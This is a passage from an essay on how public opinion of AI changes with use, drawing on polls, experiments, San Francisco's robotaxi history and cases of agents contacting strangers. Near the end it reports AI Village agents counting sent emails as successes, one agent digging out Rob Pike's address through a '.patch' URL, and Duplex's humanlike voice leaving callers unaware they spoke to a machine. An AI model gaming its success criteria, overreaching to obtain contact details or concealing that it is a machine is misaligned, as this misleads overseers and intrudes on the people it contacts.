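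It is uncertain how far this applies to chatbots. Participants who had not seen the model at work had more confidence in it than in the human forecaster, so their trust could fall a long way. They also saw the right answer after every forecast, which made each error obvious. Chatbot users are seldom shown the right answer, although many catch mistakes anyway. Eom, Mackey and colleagues (2026) found in *U.S. Public Attitudes on Artificial Intelligence* that 53 per cent of 2,519 US adults surveyed in October 2025 had seen AI give them a wrong answer that sounded real. Use kept growing regardless. Participants in the experiment could bet on themselves with no extra effort, whereas giving up a chatbot may mean an extra hour of work.

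Control seems to reduce the aversion. The follow-up paper, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, found that people will use an imperfect algorithm if they can modify its forecasts even slightly. Americans have a similar preference in medicine. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March poll of 1,397 adults, asked who should read their medical scans if an AI tool had proved more accurate than a human. Eighty-one per cent wanted both, 14 per cent only the human and 3 per cent only the AI. AI agents appeal to companies partly because they act without such checks, and that independence may put people off.

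### Harms that most users never meet

Experience can also make people too relaxed. In *Decisions From Experience and the Effect of Rare Events in Risky Choice* (Hertwig, Barron and colleagues, 2004), 100 students in Israel chose between simple gambles for small sums. Half read the odds, and the other half learned what each gamble paid by clicking its button on a screen as often as they liked before choosing.

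In one problem the students could lose 3 points for certain or take a 10 per cent chance of losing 32. Only 36 per cent of those who had read the odds took the gamble, but 72 per cent of those who had learned by clicking did. The other five problems showed the same tendency, and it was clear in four of them. People who learned from experience acted as if rare events mattered less than their odds warranted, while those who read a description acted as if rare events mattered more.

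Students who learned by clicking made a median of 15 clicks per problem, or about seven per button. An event with a 10 per cent chance of happening on each try has a 48 per cent chance of not happening in seven tries. Averaged over the problems, 78 per cent of these students met the rare event less often than its odds would predict. They may have judged what they saw sensibly but seen too little. Each problem had only 25 students in each group, playing for cents, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare harm.

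Suppose, with invented numbers, that an AI agent fails seriously on one task in 1,000, and that a million people each give it 100 tasks. About 905,000 of them will never see a serious failure and will reasonably conclude that the agent is safe. The other 95,000 or so will see at least one. Others will learn about the danger by reading their accounts, and people give too much weight to rare events they know only from description. The same agent could then have many contented users and a frightened public. Hertwig and colleagues describe a similar split over vaccines, between parents who read that about one child in 14,000 has a seizure after vaccination and doctors who have hardly ever seen one.

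That contentment could also end quickly. Hertwig and colleagues suggest that people give extra weight to the most recent events, so a user who has just lost money to an agent may overrate the danger as much as they underrated it the week before.

### Six years of polls

The three main US poll series ask different questions. Pew Research Center's *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI* (2026) reports whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes people more concerned than excited, more excited than concerned, or equally both. The latest answers come from 3,488 adults in June 2026. Gallup's *Americans Cool Toward AI* (2026) reports whether people think AI does more harm than good, more good than harm, or equal amounts. Quinnipiac asks whether AI will do more good or more harm in "your day-to-day life" and offers no middle answer.

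| Percentage of US adults | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited (Pew Research Center) | 37 | 38 | 52 | 51 | 50 | 52 |
| AI does more harm than good (Gallup) | – | – | 40 | – | 31 | 39 |
| AI will do more harm in daily life (Quinnipiac University) | – | – | – | – | 44 | 55 |
| Use ChatGPT (Gottfried and colleagues) | – | – | 18 | 23 | 34 | 44 |
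| Use any AI chatbot (Gottfried and colleagues) | – | – | – | 33 | – | 49 |

Chatbot use rose from 33 to 49 per cent and concern rose from 37 to 52, but the two rises happened at different times. Concern jumped by 14 points between 2022 and 2023, when ChatGPT was new and fewer than one adult in five had used it. Since then, use of ChatGPT has more than doubled, while Pew's measure of concern has stayed between 50 and 52. The real growth in chatbot use may be larger than the figures suggest, because in 2026 Pew changed its question from whether people had "ever used" a chatbot to whether they "ever use" one. Someone who had tried a chatbot once and given up might say yes to the old question and no to the new one.

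The share of Americans who told Gallup that AI does more harm than good fell nine points between 2023 and 2025, then rose eight points over the following year. Use of AI grew throughout, so this pattern is hard to explain if use steadily makes people either like or dislike AI. Gallup also found that between 2023 and 2026, the share who thought AI was worse than humans fell by seven points for driving a car, six for financial advice and five for medical advice. Americans came to see AI as more capable during the same years in which many of them soured on it. If algorithm aversion were the main cause, their opinion of AI's abilities should have fallen too.

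Quinnipiac found the steepest recent change in opinion. Between April 2025 and March 2026, the share of people expecting AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives rose by 11 points. The share expecting more good than harm fell by four points, and the share with no opinion fell by seven. Much of the shift may therefore have come from people who previously had no opinion. Over the same period, the share who had used AI to research a topic rose from 37 to 51 per cent, and the share who had never used an AI tool fell from 33 to 27 per cent.

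The Sentience Institute, a nonprofit that studies how people regard the moral standing of other beings, has asked Americans the same questions since 2021. Gault (2026), in *Americans Don't Think Sentient AI Should Have Rights, Increasingly Hate It*, reports that the share who believe sentient machines will be harmful to humans rose from 69 per cent in 2021 to more than 82 per cent in 2026. This rise doesn't support the article's summary line, that people dislike AI more the more they interact with it, because a national average doesn't compare people who use AI a lot with people who don't. The question is also about sentient machines, which are very different from the chatbots people use now.

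In several other countries, opinion of AI improved as chatbots spread, which counts against any simple link between use and dislike. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) cites Ipsos polls that asked people in 30 countries whether the benefits of AI outweigh the drawbacks. Between 2022 and 2025, agreement rose by 12 points in Germany, 10 in France, 9 in China and 5 in Great Britain.

American opinion of AI has moved for reasons that have little to do with use. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don't Want It in Charge* (2026) reports that 56 per cent of Democrats and 45 per cent of Republicans in late 2024 had confidence in AI to act in the public interest. By August 2026, the figure had fallen to 44 per cent among Democrats and risen to 56 per cent among Republicans, while the national figure stayed at about 46. The White House changed hands in between, which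 is a likelier cause than any change in how people use chatbots.

### Adults under 30

Pew's national figure stayed flat because younger and older adults moved in opposite directions. The share more concerned than excited about AI rose from 42 per cent in 2023 to 55 per cent in 2026 among adults under 30, and fell from 59 to 47 per cent among those aged 50 to 64. Gallup found an even sharper shift among adults under 30. The share who said AI does more harm than good was 30 per cent in 2023, 27 in 2024, 36 in 2025 and 47 in 2026.

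The young are also among the heaviest users. Most adults under 30 use chatbots, but Pew Research Center found in February that only 14 per cent of them expect AI to have a positive effect on society. Using AI may have lowered their opinion of it, but they also have reasons to worry that do not depend on using a chatbot, such as its effect on jobs. Pew found that the share of young adults who expect AI to lead to fewer jobs rose from 61 to 73 per cent in two years. Gallup, asking a similar question, found a rise from 62 to 75 per cent in one year. In Quinnipiac's poll, 81 per cent of Gen Z (people born from 1997 to 2008) expected fewer job opportunities, the highest share of any generation, though only 21 per cent of those with jobs used AI at work.

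Other answers in the Quinnipiac poll suggest that young people may not be unusually hostile to AI. Fifty-five per cent of Gen Z expected AI to do more harm than good in their daily lives, about the same as for millennials (52), Generation X (57) and baby boomers (58).

Averages for age groups can't show whether using AI changes people's opinion of it. If half of a generation takes up chatbots while the other half grows angry about them, the averages will show a group that uses AI more and likes it less, even if the users' own opinion hasn't changed.

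### How use and concern can rise together

The averages can be very misleading. In a hypothetical town of 1,000 adults, 300 already use AI in 2024, another 200 start over the next two years, and 500 never do. Bad news about AI raises the share who are concerned by 15 percentage points in every group, while starting to use AI lowers it by 10 points.

| Group (invented numbers) | People | Concerned in 2024 | Concerned in 2026 |
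|---|---|---|---|
| Already used AI in 2024 | 300 | 90 (30%) | 135 (45%) |
| Started between 2024 and 2026 | 200 | 100 (50%) | 110 (55%) |
| Never used AI | 500 | 320 (64%) | 395 (79%) |
| Whole town | 1,000 | 510 (51%) | 640 (64%) |

Using AI has reduced concern about it, even though both use and concern have risen across the town. Between 2024 and 2026, use rose from 30 to 50 per cent and concern from 51 to 64 per cent. Users were less concerned than non-users in both years, by 30 per cent to 60 in 2024 and by 49 to 79 in 2026. If nobody had started using AI, 66 per cent of the town would be concerned, rather than 64.

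Interviewing only the new users twice would also give the wrong answer, since their concern rose from 50 to 55 per cent. To find the effect of use, a researcher has to compare them with people who never started. Concern among those non-users rose by 15 points over the same two years, so use kept concern 10 points lower than it would otherwise have been.

The opposite mistake is to compare users with non-users in a single year. The gap in 2026 is 30 points, but most of it existed before the new users began, because people who were already relaxed about AI were more likely to try it. *Who Bears the Risk When Generative AI Enters Transport* (2026), which examined use and attitudes in Pew's 2024 data, also distinguishes a treatment effect, in which use shapes attitudes, from a selection effect, in which attitudes influence who uses AI. A one-time survey can't separate the two, even after controls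 for age, income and politics.

### Users and non-users

Surveys usually find the gap between users and non-users that the example assumes. In the survey by Li and colleagues, most non-users of generative AI had a negative opinion of its abilities and effects, while both casual and proficient users were overwhelmingly positive. Only 6.5 per cent of the 960 participants, roughly 60 people, were non-users. They seldom reported any experience with these tools, so bad experiences can't explain much of their dislike.

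Quinnipiac found a similar but smaller gap between white-collar and blue-collar employees. Among white-collar employees, 49 per cent used AI in their jobs and 50 per cent expected it to do more harm than good in their daily lives, compared with 18 and 59 per cent of blue-collar employees. People who said they knew a great deal about AI were much more likely to be excited about it than those who knew hardly anything (44 per cent against 12), but they were also more likely to be very concerned (50 against 31).

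The most detailed study of familiarity with AI, *Adopting AI* (Horowitz, Kahn and colleagues, 2023), uses data from before ChatGPT. It surveyed 1,000 US adults in 2018 and another 1,000 in 2020 about driverless cars, autonomous surgery, autonomous weapons and automated cyber defence. The 2020 survey scored each person's familiarity from 0 to 5, using questions about whether they used AI at home or at work, took recommendations from services such as Netflix, and could identify examples of AI.

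Support among people with high familiarity with AI was 9 per cent higher for driverless cars, 10 per cent higher for autonomous surgery and 6 per cent higher for cyber defence than among people with low familiarity. Support for weapons did not differ significantly. Experience of using AI accounted for the pattern. Scores on the knowledge questions had no significant relation to support, though the questions may have been too hard.

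In the paper's subtitle, familiarity breeds "both trust and contempt". The contempt comes more from familiarity with a task, such as driving, than from familiarity with AI. Horowitz and colleagues argued that people who already hand a task to someone else will find it easier to hand it to a machine, while people who do it themselves will resist. Their clearest result was on ride-hailing. Forty-two per cent of people who had never used an app such as Uber supported driverless cars, compared with more than 60 per cent of people who had. The difference was still almost 20 per cent after they controlled for demographics and familiarity with AI.

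Other tests gave the same idea less support. People without a driving licence were slightly more supportive of driverless cars than people with one, but only 123 people had no licence and the difference was not significant. Surgery was no more popular than driverless cars, although it should have been if the idea were right, since patients always hand surgery to someone else. Almost everywhere, people were more willing to support a technology for society than to use it themselves.

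Average support for using AI in surgery, weapons and cyber defence fell slightly between 2018 and 2020, while support for driverless cars barely changed. Overall support therefore declined a little even though greater familiarity was linked to greater support, much as in the invented town.

### Following the same people over time

Interviewing the same people before and after they start using AI shows how use changes opinion better than comparing different people once. *ChatGPT Use Reduces Uncertainty on Healthcare AI* followed a Danish panel of 5,899 people, who were asked about AI in healthcare in 2022 and again in 2024, by which time many had tried ChatGPT. People who were undecided in 2022 were more likely to come to see benefits if they had used ChatGPT. Among people who already had an opinion, ChatGPT users were less likely than non-users to become unsure. Overall, attitudes became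 slightly more cautious.

This is the closest real match to the invented town, where use pushes people's opinions one way and something else pushes the population's opinion the other way. It is not proof that ChatGPT changed anyone's mind, because people chose whether to try it, and the undecided people who did may already have been leaning towards approval.

*Early Signals of Problematic AI Use* (2026) reports a different pattern in a smaller panel of 114 people, whose self-assessed dependence on AI rose over more than a year. Their average score for positive attitudes rose from 3.84 to 3.90 and then fell to 3.65. Their negative attitudes also rose slightly and then fell. They relied on AI more but felt less strongly about it in either direction, which doesn't fit acceptance or contempt very well. Many people feel this way about their electricity supplier, and very few protest against it.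 But the sample was small, and without a comparison group it is impossible to know whether use caused the change.

Randomised trials remove the selection problem because people are assigned to conditions by chance. In one laboratory experiment, three 20-minute sessions with ChatGPT made people more accepting of AI, though the effect depended on how they used it. *AI emotional support is better only when chosen* (2026) describes a longer trial, in which participants talked to ChatGPT for at least five minutes a day for 28 days. The researchers randomly assigned them to discuss personal topics, impersonal topics or any topic they liked, and to use text, a neutral voice or an expressive voice. At the start, participants said whether they would take a personal problem to an AI, to a human or to both.

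As the paper's title states, emotional support from AI was better only for people who had chosen it, but it shifted preferences even among people who had not. Habit can evidently change whom people want to confide in. But every participant used ChatGPT, so the trial could not measure the effect of using it compared with not using it. Wanting to confide in a chatbot is also different from approving of AI's effect on the country.

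On balance, the studies suggest that using AI makes people more accepting of it, but the effect is too small to outweigh whatever is making the wider public more worried. Neither trial gave participants an AI agent that could spend money or send messages. The algorithm aversion experiments show that opinion can worsen when people see an algorithm make errors, and an agent's errors are harder to overlook than a chatbot's.

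### The Stockholm congestion charge

A citywide policy offers a different kind of test, since nobody in the city can opt out of it. In January 2006, Stockholm began a seven-month trial of charging drivers to enter or leave the city centre, with a referendum to follow. Before the trial, only about a third of residents were in favour. Traffic across the boundary fell by about a fifth, and most of the lost traffic returned when the trial ended in July.

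In September 2006, a little over half of the city's voters backed the charge. The government made it permanent in August 2007, and support kept growing, reaching about two-thirds by the end of that year and more than 70 per cent within a few years. People who had dreaded the charge found that it was less trouble than they expected and that the roads were visibly emptier.

Some of this shift may have been resignation, since people often come to prefer whatever arrangement is already in place. Stockholm also had no comparison group, and most of the neighbouring municipalities that held their own referendums voted against the charge. Living with an unpopular measure does not reliably make it popular. Gothenburg, Sweden's second-largest city, introduced a similar charge in 2013, and 57 per cent of its voters rejected it in an advisory referendum the following year.

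The drivers who paid Stockholm's congestion charge were largely the ones who enjoyed the clearer roads. They could see the difference within weeks, and they knew they would get a vote. A person who answers an AI sales call has none of these advantages. Robotaxis are closer to Stockholm's case, because a whole city sees them every day and residents can judge for themselves whether the streets have become safer or more annoying.

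## Robotaxis: a city that changed its mind

Driverless taxis are the best available test of how people react to AI agents in person, because many people have encountered one on the street without choosing to. San Francisco has the most useful record of opinion, because a pollster surveyed voters there in 2023, at a bad moment for the cars, and again almost two years later.

### Cones, Cruise and fires

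In 2023, Waymo and Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, ran driverless cars in San Francisco. The cars sometimes stopped in the road and blocked buses and fire engines. That summer, protesters found that putting a traffic cone on a car's bonnet would stop the car until someone removed the cone, and they posted videos showing how. In August, the California Public Utilities Commission, which licenses taxi-like services, let both companies charge for rides across the city at any hour, although the city's fire and transport departments had objected.

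Within days, a group of driverless Cruise cars froze in North Beach on a concert night and blocked traffic, another Cruise car got stuck in wet cement, and another crashed into a fire engine on an emergency call. The Japan Times described these incidents and the death of a small dog run over by a robotaxi. That month, the audience at a Patti Smith concert booed when the emcee thanked Waymo for its sponsorship.

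Cruise's worst accident happened on 2 October. A human driver hit a woman who was crossing the street and threw her into the path of a Cruise car, which braked but still struck her. The car then dragged her about 20 feet while trying to pull over. On 24 October the state's Department of Motor Vehicles suspended Cruise's driverless permits, saying that the cars were unsafe and that the company had misrepresented safety information. Cruise took its driverless cars off the road across the country, and General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

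Attacks on the cars continued after Cruise left. In February 2024 a crowd celebrating Lunar New Year in San Francisco's Chinatown smashed the windows of an empty Waymo and set it on fire. People burned several more in Los Angeles in June 2025 during protests against immigration raids, so those fires are weak evidence of hostility to driverless cars.

The motive is a little clearer in Denver, where Waymo began public service in September 2026. *Vigilante Driving Around Trapping Waymos With Orange Traffic Cones* (Tangermann, 2026) describes a man who hems the cars in with cones and throws eggs at them. His Toyota is registered to a company that supplies cars to Lyft drivers, so he may fear for his income. *Some Guy In Denver Has Been Egging Waymo's Robotaxis For Months* (Stumpf) reports that police attribute about 30 eggings to him. One person seems to have carried out all of these attacks,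 but in a table of incidents, 30 in three months could look like widespread public anger.

Waymo kept growing through all this. It opened to everyone in San Francisco in June 2024, and Hubbard reports that September 2026 was its busiest month yet in California. But it also kept having problems. During a power cut in December 2025, hundreds of its cars stopped at San Francisco junctions because they could not cope without traffic lights.

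After the fireworks on 4 July 2026, dozens more Waymo robotaxis got stuck in heavy traffic near the Golden Gate Bridge, and some ran out of power and needed towing (The Machine Record, *Dozens of Waymo robotaxis were stranded in heavy post-fireworks traffic*). Barmann (2026), in *Waymo Under Fire For July 4th Traffic Debacle*, reports that Mayor Daniel Lurie took the matter up with the state, and describes a passenger left helpless inside a car while vandals attacked it. In November the state ordered Waymo off California's freeways, calling the cars an "imminent hazard". KTVU's *Waymo ordered to stop driving on California freeways due to 'imminent hazard'* (2026) links the order to the cars' encounters with construction zones on Highway 101.

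### What San Franciscans told pollsters

GrowSF, a local advocacy group that favours robotaxis, commissioned polls asking whether voters supported or opposed "allowing fully autonomous, driverless vehicles to operate on San Francisco roads" and carry passengers. GrowSF's *Autonomous Vehicle Support* (2025) reports that support rose from 44 per cent in September 2023 to 67 per cent in July 2025, while opposition fell from 51 to 29 per cent. The 2025 poll reached 802 voters by phone and online, in English and Chinese, with a margin of error of 3.5 points.

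The wording is neutral, and a 23-point rise is far too large to be sampling error. GrowSF's sympathies could have affected the level of support in each poll, but they are unlikely to explain the rise. The date of the first poll matters more. It was taken in September 2023, just after the commission's decision and the run of accidents that followed, so support may have been unusually low. It also came before the Cruise collision, so the two polls don't show how far opinion fell that autumn.

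Strong opposition dropped from 35 to 16 per cent. This fall matters more for backlash than the rise in overall support, because people who are strongly opposed are the most likely to turn up at a hearing or put a traffic cone on a robotaxi's bonnet. The polls can't confirm GrowSF's conclusion that real-world performance won over the most vocal critics, because they did not follow the same people, and voters who are no longer angry may just have lost interest.

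In a *San Francisco Chronicle* poll of 1,077 registered voters in May 2026, 42 per cent called self-driving cars a good thing, 18 per cent were negative and 39 per cent had mixed feelings, according to the newspaper's article as republished by Mass Transit. Support was much lower than in GrowSF's poll, which offered no middle answer, but among people who took a side, 70 per cent were favourable in both polls. The polls asked different questions, so the comparison is limited, but it suggests that the power cut in December did not undo the city's shift in opinion.

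Opinion in San Francisco also varies with political leaning. Among self-described progressives, 25 per cent were favourable and 30 per cent against, compared with 54 per cent favourable and 10 per cent against among moderates. Jeffrey Tumlin, the city's former transport chief, told the *Chronicle* that progressives would naturally be more suspicious of any technology that threatens to replace workers.

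### Los Angeles, Toronto and the rest of the United States

Los Angeles has had Waymos for years, but its residents seem much less satisfied. The USC Schaeffer Center's *Rise of the Machines* (2026) surveyed 1,280 people in Los Angeles County between February and May 2026. In the past year, 5 per cent had used a driverless taxi, compared with 28 per cent who had used a service such as Uber or Lyft. Driverless cars were rated safe or very safe from accidents by 9 per cent, the lowest score for any form of transport.

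That figure is less damning than it looks, because respondents gave everything low ratings. Only 27 per cent rated private cars safe, and the 12 per cent for Uber and Lyft was not significantly different from Waymo's 9. Much of the county also lies outside Waymo's service area. On safety from harassment or crime, driverless cars scored 23 per cent, second only to private cars, and their advantage over Uber and Lyft came almost entirely from women. Of the women surveyed, 21 per cent felt safe from harassment in a driverless taxi and 13 per cent in one with a driver. The results don't contradict the San Francisco polls, because respondents were not asked whether the county should allow the cars, and people can want a service to exist while doubting its driving.

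Toronto is at a much earlier stage. Waymo began testing there in October 2026 and plans to carry passengers in 2028. *Toronto residents weigh in on driverless Waymo vehicles in new survey* (Wilson, 2026) reports on an automated phone poll of 1,000 residents that Liaison Strategies conducted in November. Sixty-four per cent supported testing with a human driver at the wheel, but only 36 per cent supported paid rides without one. Offered two $20 rides arriving at the same time, 71 per cent chose the car with a driver and 15 per cent chose Waymo. A $5 discount raised Waymo's share to 27 per cent.

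YouGov's *Driverless Cars* (2026), an online survey of 1,112 adult U.S. citizens in May, has the closest national match to GrowSF's question. It asked respondents about allowing driverless taxis in their own city or town.

| Place and date | Poll | Support (%) | Oppose (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, September 2023 | GrowSF | 44 | 51 |
| San Francisco, July 2025 | GrowSF | 67 | 29 |
| United States, May 2026 | YouGov | 31 | 51 |
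| Toronto, November 2026 (paid rides) | Liaison Strategies, in Wilson | 36 | 51 |

Most Americans have no local experience of driverless taxis. Only 19 per cent of YouGov's respondents thought they were available where they lived. Bishop (2026) found in *5% of Americans say they’ve ridden in a driverless car* that 71 per cent of adults would be uncomfortable riding in one.

National opinion has hardly improved in years. James's *More Americans See Driverless Car Future; Few Show Interest* found that 13 per cent of adults in October 2025 thought the roads would be safest if every car were driverless, down from 18 per cent in 2018. JD Power's *Confidence in Self-Driving Vehicles Remains Stalled* (2026) measures vehicle owners' comfort with self-driving vehicles and interest in buying them. Their score rose from 37 out of 100 in 2023 to 39 in 2024 and was still 39 in 2026. Waymo has gained riders,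 but YouGov's *Tracking Waymo's appeal* (2026) found that Americans' impression of the brand declined in 2026 even as more of them considered using it. Rising passenger numbers are therefore a poor guide to what people who don't ride think.

In the national polls, people expected to feel about as unsafe riding in a driverless car as walking near one. Starr's claim about voluntary risk implies that they should feel much easier about riding, because they choose to do it. In YouGov's survey, 61 per cent would feel unsafe as a passenger, 62 per cent as a pedestrian in a city with driverless cars, and 58 per cent as a driver there. In *America Meets the Self-Driving Car*, Batur and Pendyala surveyed 8,567 adults, of whom 25 per cent would be comfortable riding alone and 22 per cent walking or cycling nearby. These polls are an imperfect test of Starr's claim, because most respondents were imagining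 both situations and feeling safe is different from accepting a risk.

### Why opinion changed

GrowSF's first explanation is that residents got used to the cars. If so, a newly opened city should start out hostile and warm up over months or years, whoever runs the service. Surveys that compare places are consistent with this. Kothari reports in *Americans Are Warming Up To Robotaxis* that 52 per cent of consumers in Waymo's service areas thought robotaxis should be legal, against 34 per cent elsewhere. Austin had paid Waymo rides before Dallas and Houston, and in a June 2026 poll for an advocacy group that wants stricter rules, 36 per cent of respondents in Austin considered the cars safe, against 25 per cent in Dallas and 22 per cent in Houston, according to FOX 4's *Poll* (2026).

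But Waymo chose to open in large cities. Marist Poll's *Majority of Americans Not Likely to Ride in Self-Driving Taxi* (2025) found that 31 per cent of big-city residents were very likely to try a driverless taxi, compared with 14 per cent in suburbs and 9 per cent in rural areas. Most of them had never had the chance to ride in one. Some of the gap that Kothari reports probably existed before the cars arrived.

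San Francisco's experience suggests that familiarity alone does not make people accept robotaxis. By September 2023 its residents had been seeing driverless cars for longer than almost anyone else in the country, and 51 per cent opposed them. The kind of exposure people have must matter as well as its length.

Waymo says its cars have 82 per cent fewer airbag deployments than average human drivers. Tumlin has long questioned the companies' safety reports, and points out that the cars add traffic, which makes crashes more likely even when the cars don't cause them. Whatever the true figure, few people seem to be aware of it. In YouGov's survey, 65 per cent thought a car with an average driver was safer to ride in than a driverless one, and 7 per cent thought the driverless car was safer.

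The published safety record does not seem to be what persuades people, since it is already available when a company enters a new city, and Toronto has not started out favourable. Forty-five per cent of its residents expect driverless cars to make the streets more dangerous for people walking or cycling, while 19 per cent expect them to make the streets safer. San Francisco's supporters did give safety as their main reason, with 30 per cent saying in their own words that the cars were safer than human drivers. They may have learned this by watching the cars brake for them at crossings, or they may have come to like the cars first and then judged them safe, as the affect heuristic would predict.

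Cruise's exit explains the timing of San Francisco's recovery well. Cruise was responsible for the most notorious failures of 2023 and was still operating when GrowSF ran its first poll. By the second, Waymo was almost the only operator. If Cruise's exit explains the recovery, a new city served only by Waymo should start close to San Francisco's 67 per cent and stay there. Toronto's 36 per cent counts against this, although Torontonians have also read about Cruise and may not distinguish between the companies. Cruise's departure probably sped up the recovery in San Francisco but wasn't enough to win people over elsewhere.

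Another possibility is that the cars please far more people than they harm. Waymo's California figures for the third quarter of 2026 work out at about one collision for every 20,000 rides. Riders do like the cars. Of people who had ridden in one, 40 per cent told Pew Research Center they would be extremely or very comfortable doing so, compared with 5 per cent of those who had not, though many riders tried one because they were already comfortable with the idea.

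Riders probably don't account for all of San Francisco's shift, and some people who had never been inside a Waymo probably changed their minds too. Suppose instead that only riders changed their minds, and that every rider ended up in favour. If 44 per cent of riders had been in favour beforehand, like everyone else, 41 per cent of the city's voters would have had to take a ride by July 2025 to raise support by 23 points. If 60 per cent of riders had already been in favour, the figure would be 58 per cent. San Francisco must have a higher share of riders than Los Angeles County's 5 per cent, but either figure would be very high for a service that had been open to everyone for 13 months.

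If local politics drives backlash, a new city's reaction will depend more on how well organised its drivers are and how much power its council has than on public opinion. The events of 2026 fit this explanation best. Opposition from the mayor, the taxi lobby and unions has kept Waymo out of New York, according to *New York City has defeated Waymo* (Popa, 2026). *Drivers’ unions rally against Waymo* (Petersen, 2026) describes an October rally in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Minneapolis considered requiring companies to put a human monitor, paid at least the minimum wage, in every driverless taxi, according to *Minneapolis is pushing for drivers to sit behind the wheel of Waymos* (Rogelberg, 2026). The mayor criticised the ordinance, and *Minneapolis City Council to vote on robotaxi regulation Thursday* (MPR News, 2026) noted that a veto was possible.

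San Diego shows how fast this can happen even where the cars are already running. Compton reported on 2 September that Waymo was opening to the public there after tens of thousands of people in three cities had signed up. Twelve days later the council voted unanimously to ask the state to let cities decide whether and how driverless cars may operate, according to Voice of San Diego's *City Council Wants a Say on Waymo* (2026). Residents had little time to form a view from experience, but news from elsewhere had reached them before the cars arrived. Trevellyan's *San Diego City Council calls for more safeguards surrounding robotaxis* (2026) mentions recent headlines about the cars getting in the way of emergency crews. Many Americans would sympathise with the council, since 74 per cent of those in Batur and Pendyala's survey wanted communities to have a say in how AI is used in transport.

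The council had to ask because California's state agencies issue the permits. San Francisco's officials were in the same position in 2023, when they objected and lost. If they had been able to keep the cars out, voters in 2025 would have had no experience with them that could change their minds. All the evidence that opposition fades therefore comes from places where opponents could not stop the cars, and it may have little relevance to a city like New York, where they could.

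The evidence so far makes it unlikely that riders alone or the published safety record explain the shift in San Francisco. It can't separate the effect of familiarity from that of Cruise's departure, because the city experienced both in the same 22 months. Polls in Denver, San Diego and Tampa could help, since Cruise never carried passengers in any of them. A pollster could ask voters there GrowSF's question now and again in two years. If familiarity was the main cause in San Francisco, support should start near Toronto's level and climb. If Cruise was the problem, support should start high and barely move. Wide differences between the three cities that matched the strength of their drivers' organisations would point to local politics.

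### From cars to software

San Francisco's experience is encouraging for companies that make software agents, but those agents will lack several advantages that helped robotaxis. A cyclist who passes ten Waymos on the way to work sees ten cars drive properly. An agent that negotiates a bill or sorts job applications does its ordinary work out of sight, so people who don't use it will mostly notice it when something goes wrong. If San Franciscans warmed to the cars by watching them, the public has no obvious way to warm to software agents as they did.

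The same invisibility could also protect agents. Everyone at a blocked junction can see which car is blocking it, and someone will film it, but a person whose application an agent wrongly rejects may never learn that it made a mistake. Anger at software agents may therefore build more slowly than anger at robotaxis did in San Francisco in 2023. It may also be less accurate, since people will be judging agents by one leaked scandal, with no daily experience to compare it with.

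Bad operators of software agents will also be harder to remove. Two companies ran the driverless taxis in San Francisco, both had their names on the cars, and one state department could take the worse of them off the road in a day. Software agents are made by many developers and used by many more businesses, and most need no permit. A person who gets a dishonest call from one company's agent has little reason to trust the next agent that calls, even if a more careful company runs it.

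Robotaxis also offer something to almost everyone they affect. A pedestrian who resents a Waymo in the morning can hail one that night, and a woman who has never used one may still like knowing that she could get home without a strange man driving. People who get calls from an AI sales agent aren't also its users. The agents most like robotaxis are those that the same people will both use and encounter, such as assistants that book tables or arrange meetings with other people's assistants, and San Francisco is a reasonable guide to how the public will react to them.

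## Meeting an agent one did not choose

Some people have been furious to hear from a stranger's agent, even when the message took less than a minute to deal with. One explanation is that anger depends more on whether a person is the agent's user or a recipient than on how much harm the agent does. If so, recipients would resent a trivial intrusion more than users resent a serious mistake by their own agent.

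People's ratings of involuntary risks support this idea only inconsistently. Since 2018, however, several agents have contacted strangers in public view, and some of those strangers have written about it.

### Phone calls from Google

In May 2018 Google announced Duplex, a system that phones businesses to make appointments for its users. At the company's developer conference, chief executive Sundar Pichai played recordings of Duplex booking a haircut and talking to a restaurant employee. The people who answered apparently did not know that the caller was a machine, and its voice gave them little reason to suspect it. Leviathan and Matias (2018) explained in *Google Duplex* that the system said "hmm" and "uh" to fill pauses while it was processing, as people do when they gather their thoughts.

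Developers in the hall cheered Google's Duplex demonstration, but the sociologist Zeynep Tufekci called it "horrifying" and objected that the added noises were meant to deceive the person on the other end of the call (Meyer, 2018, *Google Should Have Thought About Duplex’s Ethical Issues Before Showing It Off*).

The calls themselves caused no obvious harm, since a salon took a booking much as it would from anyone else. Tufekci had not taken either call. The developers seem to have imagined having such an assistant, while the critics seem to have imagined picking up the phone. So an agent that contacts one stranger in front of a large audience can anger many people it will never contact.

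People knew that Google was responsible for Duplex, and the company responded to the criticism within two days by promising to build in disclosure. It was less clear how Duplex should disclose that it was a machine. Bloomberg's *Google grapples with 'horrifying' reaction to Duplex AI experiment* (2018) quotes Scott Huffman, an executive on the assistant team, who opposed an obviously robotic voice because "people will probably hang up". He suggested that Duplex could introduce itself as the Google assistant calling for a client. Silicon UK's *Google's Duplex Now Identifies Itself As A Robot* (2018) reports that Duplex was identifying itself as a machine by the time Google was preparing its first public trials in summer 2018.

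Google now does this on a larger scale, with a Search feature that phones local businesses, such as pet groomers and dry cleaners, to ask about prices and availability (*More advanced AI capabilities are coming to Search*). Each call opens with an announcement that it is automated, as TechSpot's *Hate calling businesses?* reported at the launch in 2025. But the system calls businesses unless they opt out, according to PPC Land, so Google has addressed disclosure but largely not consent.

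The complaint has changed accordingly. TechSpot worried that businesses would field many enquiries that never turn into bookings. A groomer who takes ten calls from price-comparing agents for every dog she washes loses working time, so the objection to honest calls in 2025 had more to do with harm than the objection to deceptive calls in 2018 did.

### Thank-you notes from AI Village

In AI Village, a project run by the non-profit Sage, AI agents with their own computers and email accounts pursue goals while the public watches. On 22 December 2025, Sage told the agents to perform random acts of kindness, which would count only if the recipients confirmed that they appreciated them. According to AI Digest's *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), the project's own account, written by an AI model, the agents sent hundreds of unsolicited emails to developers and educators and mostly counted what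 they had sent.

On Christmas Day, an AI agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 emailed Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language, to praise four decades of his work. Pike replied publicly that he couldn't remember the last time he had been so angry.

The email named the model and the project and told Pike that he was dealing with an AI system, but the agent took more liberty in finding his address. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the episode from the project's logs and found that the agent had added ".patch" to the web address of one of Pike's code changes, which reveals the author's email.

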